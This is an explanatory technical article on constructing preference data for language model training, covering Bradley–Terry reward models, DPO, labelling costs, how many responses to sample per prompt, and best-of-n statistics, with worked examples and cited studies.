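# How many responses to sample, and from what distribution, when building preference data for language models

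## How preference datasets are made and used

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each stored with two or more responses and a record of which response a labeller thought better. Developers use such datasets in the later stages of making a language model, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions through supervised fine-tuning. They use comparisons at this stage partly because labellers can give them easily. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to pin down as a single correct response.

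Developers can use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a quality score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, most notably with direct preference optimization (DPO). The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

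### From a prompt to a stored pair

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. In it, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because political offices change hands. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. Training needs only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, which together form a preference pair. The pair contains no information about how much better the chosen response was, or about answers the labeller wasn't shown.

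Suppose a developer wants a pair like this for a new model whose training text is a little out of date. The developer first samples several answers to the prompt, called candidate responses. The number of candidates is the sampling budget, n. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on models that detect software vulnerabilities, uses eight per query. The answers differ because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software picks among them at random. Eight draws might produce five answers that name Zuma, two that name Ramaphosa, and one that names Ramaphosa and advises checking. The distribution the answers are drawn from is called the base distribution. It depends on which model or models generate the text, on decoding settings such as temperature (which controls how random the picks are), and on any later reweighting.

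A scorer may then rank the eight candidates. It is either a reward model from an earlier round or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade responses. A human or AI labeller looks at k of the candidates, where k is the labelling budget, and the developer stores a pair. Sometimes ranking and labelling are one step, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), where a judge's scores for all the candidates also determine which two become the pair.

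Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, write the probability of a record as the product of a prompt distribution, a response distribution and a preference distribution. They regard the prompts and responses as the controllable part, where more data reduces the uncertainty. They think more data is unlikely to fix the labels, because people are inconsistent with each other and with themselves. Separating the distributions is useful here because a developer can freely change the response distribution while keeping the same prompts and labellers.

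### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r and that the labeller's choice depends on the difference between two rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If answer a has reward 2 and answer b has reward 1, the reward gap is 1 and the labeller picks a with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 raises the probability to 0.95, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the model as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process,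 and warns that labels on very similar pairs may be noisy and expensive.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two high-temperature samples from a single policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's sample and a human-written summary. If two labellers each independently pick the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Using the formula for p, a reward gap of 1 gives 61% agreement and a gap of 2 gives 79%. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that all pairs in a group have the same gap and that the labellers share one notion of quality, but it suggests that the gaps in ordinary preference data may be modest.

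A developer fits the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss, to be minimised, is

L_R(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ].

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response (w for "winner"), y_l the rejected response, r_φ the reward model with parameters φ, and E an average over the stored pairs. A pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The procedure is logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

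Labellers can rank more than two responses to a prompt. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. These pairs are far from independent, because each response appears in eight of them. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they generate more pairs.

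### What the policy becomes

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest expected reward. Developers hold back from quite that, because the reward model is only reliable on responses somewhat like those it was fitted to, and a policy free to go anywhere can find text that scores well and reads badly. They therefore penalise distance from a reference model, a fixed copy of the policy that is usually taken from just before preference training. The objective is

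maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The average is over prompts x and responses y drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π_ref. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref.

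This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. For a given prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it in, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by exp(reward / β).

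Made-up numbers for the question about the president show what this does.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Zuma | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Names Ramaphosa | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Names Ramaphosa and advises a check | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At β = 1 the weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × e and 0.05 × e³, and dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. Halving β doubles every exponent, which gives the response that the reference model produced 5% of the time about 89% of the probability. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so training only redistributes probability among responses that model could already produce. A response a million times less likely than another under the reference model needs a reward about 13.8β higher to become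 equally likely.

### DPO

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For two responses to the same prompt, the term β log Z(x) is identical and cancels. What remains involves nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute directly, so the policy itself can stand in for the reward model in the loss given earlier:

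L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. Each logarithm compares the policy's probability for a stored response with the reference model's. The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with their ratio under the reference model. If labellers behave as Bradley–Terry supposes, and the pairs are plentiful and suitably spread, minimising the loss leads to the same π_opt as before. Whether the pairs are suitably spread depends on which responses the developer sampled.

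The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows as the policy's implied ranking of the pair becomes more wrong. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether its responses differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. The loss does not include the size of the true reward gap, so a developer who wants large gaps to matter more must choose pairs accordingly or change the loss.

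### Generating and labelling are separate decisions

A developer has to decide how many responses to generate per prompt, what distribution to sample them from, and which ones to have labelled. These decisions are easy to conflate because the best-known descriptions of the pipeline don't separate them. Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO with two responses sampled from the reference model and a label on that pair, so the number generated (n) and the number labelled (k) are both 2. The InstructGPT labellers ranked every response they were shown.

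A developer who generates n responses to a prompt doesn't have to label all of them. Sixty-four responses form 2,016 possible pairs, and the developer can have a person compare just one. Generating responses takes computing time, while labelling takes a person's attention or a call to a judge, so the two budgets can be set separately. If a scorer picks the pair, the 62 unlabelled responses still affect the data, because the pair was selected from all 64 and the best of 64 responses will tend to outscore a single one. Raising n then changes the stored data even when k, the number of responses labelled, stays at 2 and the base distribution stays the same.

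Preference pairs can even be made without any labelling. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For 125,000 of the pairs, the developers used model size as a rule of thumb, taking the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a small one without comparing the two. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose among responses from a pool of 23 models.

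### Why a reward model and DPO may want different data

In RLHF, the policy keeps producing new responses during training, and the reward model has to score them. The reward model's data should therefore cover whatever the policy might write, including bad and peculiar answers. As the policy changes, the data may no longer cover its responses. The InstructGPT paper describes collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, although in practice most of the comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models.

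DPO does not generate responses during training. Its loss depends on the policy only through the probabilities the policy assigns to stored responses, so it helps if the policy had some chance of producing them. The standard advice is therefore to sample pairs from the supervised model that DPO will start from. *From SFT to RL* justifies this as a way to limit the mismatch between the data and the policy. When the supervised model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses. How much this matters in experiments is contested.

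Reward models can also be trained on comparisons that DPO cannot use. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt, and shows that when scores follow a normal distribution, cross-prompt comparisons have larger reward differences on average than same-prompt comparisons. The standard DPO derivation fails for cross-prompt pairs because Z(x) differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

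Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *PILAF* that predicting labels well and improving the policy are different aims, even within DPO. The loss rewards accurate prediction on the sampled pairs, while the developer wants the policy's responses to earn high true reward, less the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They show that drawing both responses from the current policy, the usual practice, can make the gradients of these two objectives point in different directions. They conclude that the sampling distribution should be designed in its own right.

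### Preference pairs in 2026 recipes

Much recent training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, says that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work of this kind. Published recipes are more mixed. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of a modern pipeline. The *Olmo 3* report (2025) supports keeping the DPO stage, because reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. Even *Limite 1B* (2026), on a small model built for mathematics, includes a short DPO run of 140 updates with 128 pairs each. Its developers sampled no candidates for that run but took the pairs from the mathematics part of a public Olmo 3 dataset, in which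 Qwen3-32B had written the chosen responses and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones.

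## What samples and labels cost, and how many are bought

Suppose a developer generates n candidates for a prompt, has a scorer rate every one of them, and sends k to a labeller. The cost of that prompt's data is

n·g + n·s + k·a,

where g is the cost of generating one response, s the cost of scoring it automatically, and a the cost of having it labelled. Published prices are usually for a compared pair, which is 2a. If n equals k there is nothing to select, so the developer can skip the scorer and its cost. The formula leaves out the cost of the prompt itself, which matters when the choice is between more prompts and more responses.

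### What people charge

Published prices for a human comparison range from ten cents to more than ten dollars. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a piece of human preference data at about $1 or more as of 2026, with some above $10 per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use $1.30, a labour-only figure they calculated by dividing the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset, at least $60,000, by the number of records.

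Much of this spread probably comes from reading time. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair. Those for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, reports paying £9 (about $12) an hour on the crowdworking site Prolific. At that wage, 419 seconds of work costs $1.40, while a label on a TikTok comment cost 8 cents. A specialist at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $11.60 for the same time. Longer responses therefore raise a as well as g.

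Human labels also take time. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months. A developer who wants labels on the current policy's responses may not be able to wait that long.

### What machines charge

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates that a label costs $0.001 to $0.01 from a language model and $0.50 to $1.00 from a human. Its fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, so training cost even less than labelling, at under $0.0002 per example.

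Banerjee and colleagues itemize the cost of a synthetic dataset in unusual detail. An open model with 8 billion parameters wrote conversations that each ended with two candidate responses, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged which response was better. They priced both models at a commercial host's rates per million tokens (words or pieces of words). The small model cost $0.05 for input and $0.08 for output, and the judge cost $0.29 and $0.59. Generating the helpfulness conversations came to $15.56. Judging the 105,882 pairs left after filtering came to $1,052.67, which is 98.5% of the total.

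The judge was expensive because it voted 32 times on every pair, with the order of the candidates shuffled, and the majority decided the label. Each vote used about 390 output tokens, while the generator used about 220 per surviving pair, including the simulated user's side of the conversation. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote, at $0.0003, would have given the same label about 92% of the time. The disagreements were presumably concentrated on the close pairs, so whether the other 31 votes were worth the money depends on how much those pairs matter in training.

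### When to generate many and label few

For a 300-token prompt and 500-token answers, g is about $0.0004 if the model writing the answers is the size of that judge and has the same rates. A reward model reads the prompt and answer but writes nothing, so s is about $0.0002 at the input price. The table applies these illustrative figures to one stored pair (k = 2), chosen from either two or 64 candidates. The last two columns replace the answers with 10,000-token reasoning outputs, for which g is $0.006 and s is $0.003. The label price doesn't change, assuming labellers see only the final answer.

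| Labeller | Label price per pair | Short, n = 2 | Short, n = 64 | Long, n = 2 | Long, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $10 | $10.00 | $10.04 | $10.01 | $10.58 |
| Crowd worker | $1.30 | $1.30 | $1.34 | $1.31 | $1.88 |
| AI judge, 32 votes | $0.01 | $0.011 | $0.048 | $0.022 | $0.59 |
| AI judge, one vote | $0.0003 | $0.001 | $0.039 | $0.012 | $0.58 |

With a fixed budget, a larger n means fewer stored pairs. Generating 64 candidates is worthwhile if the selected pair improves the trained model more than the unselected pairs that the same money could buy. For short answers and crowd labels, the selected pair has to be worth only 1.03 unselected pairs. For expert labels the figure is 1.004, so a developer who pays experts to compare the first two samples saves almost nothing by not generating 64. The selected pair has to be worth 4.5 unselected pairs with a 32-vote judge and about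 35 with a one-vote judge.

A cheap judge also removes the reason for keeping k, the number of candidates per prompt, small. If a judge's score costs about as much as generating a response, the developer can have the judge score every candidate and use the scores as labels. The developer then chooses between sampling a few more candidates for the same prompt and sampling a few for another prompt.

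When responses contain long reasoning, the cost of sampling them matters even next to the cost of human labels. In the table, going from two candidates to 64 adds 3% to the cost of a crowd-labelled pair when the answers are short and 43% when they are long. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports sample and token counts for data that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, wrote at three levels of reasoning effort. For one mathematics source, the averages are roughly 1,100 tokens per sample at low effort, 2,400 at medium and 4,000 at high, including prompts. These averages cover only samples that passed a strict quality filter. At high effort, about 31,000 of 50,000 prompts yielded a sample that passed, and the developer also pays to generate the samples that fail.

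*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a small project that generated more responses than it labelled. The developers sampled several responses to each request from a 7-billion-parameter model and had human assessors compare the two that differed most. After DPO on about 11,000 such pairs, the model beat its pre-DPO version by 64 to 36 in side-by-side comparisons. Without a second run on randomly chosen pairs, it is hard to know how much choosing the most different responses contributed.

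### What equal budgets bought

A cheap pair may teach the model less, so buyers can't choose data on price alone. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of human or synthetic pairs with the same total cost. At their prices, $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Budgets ran from $100 to $1,000, plus a $13,000 tier for human data.

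On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where both were tried. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never overtook synthetic data. With Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the best synthetic run won 72% of comparisons against reference summaries, and the best human run won 59%. Buying a small amount of human data could make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summarisation win rate was 41% before any training, fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and recovered only at about 6,000 pairs.

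The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labeller, because the responses differed too. The synthetic candidates all came from one 8-billion-parameter model, while some of the human pairs were Reddit comments. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, so a source with better-written answers had an advantage regardless of who labelled them. The win rates also came from a language model's judgments.

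The gains from synthetic data mostly stopped within a few hundred dollars. For Olmo-3-7B, the helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further samples from a single generator and judge add less and less new information. If so, spending the next few hundred dollars on other generators, better labels or more candidates per prompt might help more. They didn't try this, and every synthetic pair in the study had n = k = 2.

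Some evidence supports spending on better labels. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Training on HelpSteer, whose 9,270 pairs come from human ratings of separate qualities, gave an average benchmark score of 58.0. Training on HH-RLHF, a human-labelled dataset from Anthropic with 158,530 pairs, gave 58.1. Because those two datasets differ in much besides their labels, a cleaner comparison is the one on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of about 61,000 pairs, which changed only how the scores were made. Averaging a judge's ratings of separate qualities gave 61.0, and using its single overall rating gave 60.3.

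### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Survey designers have a standard answer to a similar problem, in which they must decide how many villages to visit and how many households to interview in each. Let there be m prompts with k responses each. Reaching a new prompt costs c0, and each response costs c1, which is g + a if the developer labels everything generated. Some measured quantity, such as reward, varies between prompts with variance B and among responses to the same prompt with variance W. The variance of the overall average is then

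B/m + W/(mk).

A budget C buys m = C/(c0 + k·c1) prompts. Substituting this gives

(1/C) · (B + W/k) · (c0 + k·c1) = (1/C) · (B·c0 + W·c1 + k·B·c1 + W·c0/k).

Only the last two terms depend on k. Setting the derivative to zero gives B·c1 = W·c0/k², so

k* = √( c0·W / (c1·B) ).

More responses per prompt are worth buying when prompts are expensive or when responses to the same prompt differ a lot. The best k does not depend on the budget C, so a developer with more money should buy more prompts and keep k the same.

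Suppose a crowd worker earning $12 an hour spends two minutes writing each prompt and three and a half minutes reading each response. Then c0 is $0.40 and c1 is $0.70. If W equals B, k* is about 0.8. A comparison needs two responses, so the developer should buy exactly two per prompt and spend the rest of the budget on more prompts. Suppose instead that an expert writes the prompts at $5 each and a judge evaluates the responses at half a cent each, including generation. With W still equal to B, k* rises to 32, but eight responses per prompt would cost only 7% more than 32 for the same precision.

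The formula is a reasonable first guide because training also averages over examples. But it measures the precision of an average, and preference data also needs good responses and informative contrasts, which an extra candidate may supply. A developer also has to sample some responses first to learn B and W for a given model and set of prompts.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a related rule for estimating a policy's value from a sample of prompts and responses. When every response costs the same and prompts are free, the paper's error bound is smallest with one response per prompt. When processing a new prompt costs c_prefill and writing a response costs c_decode, the best number of responses per prompt is (c_prefill/c_decode)^(2/3), or one if that is larger. The exponent is 2/3 rather than the survey formula's 1/2 because the bound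 adds two standard errors, while the survey formula adds variances. The bound also does not distinguish between B and W. At the 32-billion-parameter model's prices, the rule gives one response for a 300-token question with 500-token answers, and about seven for a 20,000-token document with 500-token summaries.

### Experiments on the choice

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, held the number of labelled responses fixed and varied how many prompts they were spread over. They started from HH-RLHF, which has two responses per prompt, and added at most two more per prompt from other models. One public reward model ranked the responses, and another scored the trained models.

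Using fewer prompts, with more responses for each, gave better results. These are the average scores of LLaMA-7B after training on whole rankings, with 48,000 labelled responses in each row.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 57.50 |

With an eighth as much data, the four-response setting again did best, at 55.25 compared with 53.31 for two responses. Supervised fine-tuning on only the top-ranked response also improved when the rankings were longer. Song and colleagues attribute this to the better chance of finding a good response among more samples.

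However, the third and fourth responses came from models that had not written the original two, so the experiment confounds longer rankings with a wider base distribution. Longer rankings also gave more comparisons for the same number of labelled responses. Four responses to one prompt give six comparisons, while two prompts with two responses each give two.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the opposite for reward models. Adding prompts to the training data helped more than adding responses per prompt, when they judged a reward model by having it pick the best of several responses. Extra responses did help later, when the policy was learning from the reward model by reinforcement learning. Going from one response per prompt to four brought most of the improvement, gains slowed between eight and 16, and 16 did markedly worse on one chat benchmark. They recommend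 four or eight responses per prompt.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a test of whether more pairs per prompt improve DPO. UltraFeedback has four responses for each of about 64,000 prompts, which allows six pairs per prompt. The developers expanded the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by re-pairing the same responses. The largest version did no better on average than the smallest, and slightly worse on a few benchmarks. Adding unique prompts did help, and the developers concluded that money is better spent on new prompts. But they had added no new responses, so the test mainly shows that re-pairing old ones helps little.

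These results conflict less than they appear to, because Song and colleagues added new responses from new models, while the Tülu developers added only new pairs. Neither experiment counted the cost of prompts, which, judging by the survey formula, is often the deciding cost. The number of responses worth having also depends on how much they differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* tests an extreme case by keeping only the two middle-ranked of ten responses to each prompt. With pairs this similar, comparing responses across prompts gave a better reward model than comparing them within a prompt, because responses to the same prompt differed too little to learn much from.

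Extra responses can also help a developer decide which prompts to keep. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that samples a few pilot responses to many prompts, then generates the remaining responses only for the promising prompts. With 12,288 responses generated per training step, final accuracy was similar however the developers divided them between the two stages, even though the number used for training varied about twofold, so the pilot responses weren't wasted. The method did not use preference data, but a developer with expensive labels could screen prompts the same way before buying any.

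### Ranking several responses at once

Reading takes up most of a labeller's time, so it's worth collecting more information from each reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* reports that asking annotators to mark passages as well as choose between two responses took only 9% longer than the choice alone. Ranking also reuses the reading, since a labeller who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons from reading nine texts. Collecting those comparisons as separate tasks would take 72 readings.

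The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses carry much less information than 36 independent ones. If a labeller puts a above b and b above c, then a above c follows. Thirty-six independent comparisons could come out in about 69 billion ways, while nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. A labeller who overrates a single response may also get as many as eight of the comparisons wrong.

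The usual statistical model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses,

P(a, then b, then c) = [ e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c)) ] · [ e^r(b) / (e^r(b) + e^r(c)) ].

With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, as in the example about the South African president, the correct order has probability 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Song and colleagues used a ranking loss with a similar form.

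The model can also be used to calculate how much information a ranking provides. The calculation here assumes that the responses have nearly equal rewards, and measures information by how precisely the data determines those rewards (the Fisher information). If the developer splits a ranking of K responses into pairs, the ranking provides as much information as 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)) independent comparisons spread evenly over the same responses. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly to the ranking raises this to 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K). These figures are illustrative and assume an idealised labeller.

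| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent comparisons, split into pairs | Worth with Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information, about 6% for four responses and 12% for nine. But counting the 36 pairs from nine responses as 36 independent observations would be a serious mistake. Ranking still saves reading, since it takes nine readings and eleven separate comparisons would take about 22. However, all nine readings are for a single prompt, and sorting nine long answers may be harder than is assumed in the model.

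This also helps explain why the InstructGPT team's reward model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs together, since one pass over the data then amounted to about eight passes for the longest rankings. Keeping a prompt's pairs together also reduced computation, because the reward model processed each response only once. Averaging the losses gives every prompt the same total weight. By the calculation above, a ranking of nine contains about three times as much information as a ranking of four, so equal weights may undervalue the longer rankings somewhat.

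### What published recipes buy

Developers have mostly sampled only a few responses per prompt. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses. The developers preferred this to longer rankings because it let them collect more varied prompts. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, a worked example for users of its software, also generates two responses per prompt. The table lists these and other recipes. The top-p setting limits sampling to the most probable next tokens, here those that together make up 95% of the probability.

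| Recipe | n | k | Source of candidates | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 4–9 | 4–9 | OpenAI's own models, mostly supervised ones | People, by ranking |
| *Llama 2* | 2 | 2 | Two variants of the model, at varied temperatures | People |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 4 | 4 | Pool of open and proprietary models | Language model, rating separate qualities |
| *Tulu 3* | 4 | 4 | Random draw from a pool of models, with the model being trained added for some prompts | GPT-4o, four ratings from 1 to 5 |
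| Olmo 3 (2025), pairs made by model size | 2 | 0 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | None |
| *LLM-jp-4* | 4 | 4 | The supervised model itself, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | gpt-oss-120b, one score per response |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2 | 2 | One 8-billion-parameter model, sampled twice | Qwen3-32B, majority of 32 votes |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 2 | One model at temperatures 0.9 and 0.3 | The same model |

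The Olmo 3 developers did not need labels because they assumed that the larger model's response was better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had tested this approach on 264,806 pairs from two smaller models.

In every other row k equals n. This fits the prices where a language model does the labelling, since a judge's score costs about as little as another response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which selects pairs before labelling them, also used a language model as the judge to reduce costs. The two recipes with human labellers are harder to explain with the cost formula. At 2026 prices, generating dozens of short responses per prompt would have added only a few per cent to their developers' bills. One likely reason they didn't do this is that selecting among candidates requires a reasonably good scorer, which a team collecting its first comparisons doesn't yet have.

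The source of the candidate responses also affects the cost. A developer can reuse responses from a pool of models for any number of new policies, but responses sampled from one policy are on-policy only for that policy. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues built separate datasets for their two models, with 154,561 pairs for the smaller and 144,131 for the larger, and so paid for sampling and judging twice. The Tülu developers used a cheaper approach. When they reused prompts from supervised fine-tuning, they made 96,911 pairs entirely from other models' responses and only 19,444 that included a response from their own.

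## What each further sample adds

Generating 64 candidates instead of two adds little to the price of a human label, but it wastes money if the best of 64 is hardly better than the best of two. Suppose the rewards of the responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n responses falls below some level only if all n do. So the probability that the best lies below μ + tσ is Φ(t)^n, where Φ(t) is the probability that a single response does. Differentiating gives the density of the best reward, and averaging over that density gives the expected best, μ + e_n·σ, with

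e_n = ∫ t · n · φ(t) · Φ(t)^(n−1) dt.

Here φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all t. The value of e_n is 1/√π, or about 0.56, for two responses, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Going from five to 10 adds 0.075σ per extra sample, while going from 100 to 200 adds 0.0024σ. For very large n, e_n grows like √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm, so it keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

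The worst of n candidates lies as far below the mean as the best lies above it. The gap between them is 2.3σ for five candidates and 5.5σ for 200. Developers building DPO pairs have tried values of n across this range.

All of these gains are proportional to σ, so a larger n adds almost nothing if the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Doubling σ without lowering the mean improves the best of five as much as raising n to about 60. Real scores are often lopsided. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) measured the scores that six reward models gave to a Llama model's answers to mathematics problems. Most of the distributions had a longer tail below the mean than above it, and for these the normal formula probably overstates the gain from a large n.

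### Catching a rare response

A developer may instead want a particular kind of response to turn up at least once, such as a correct proof or an unusual failure. If it makes up a share q of the model's responses, the probability that n samples include it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

In the earlier example about the South African president, the model named Ramaphosa and advised checking the answer 5% of the time. The probability of getting at least one such response is 0.34 with eight samples and 0.96 with 64.

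If a response appears on average once in 1,000 draws, five samples have a 0.5% chance of including it, and 200 samples have an 18% chance. Reaching a 50% chance takes 693 samples, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. The 200th sample adds 82% as much to the probability of finding the response as the first, so returns diminish much more slowly than for the expected best. A developer who stops at 10 candidates because the average best has levelled off will therefore almost never see behaviour this rare.

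### How far selection moves the distribution

Choosing the best of n changes the distribution of the chosen responses. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence from the base distribution. To calculate it, rank all possible responses by reward and let u be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of a response at position u by that amount. The logarithm of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

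KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Expected best, in σ above the mean | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 response | KL from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.5% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.0% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% | 3.62 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 18% | 4.30 |

This formula is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treated it as exact. The derivation above assumes that no two samples are the same response. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, selection approaches always giving the better one, so the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 5, the true value is 0.55 and the formula gives 0.81.

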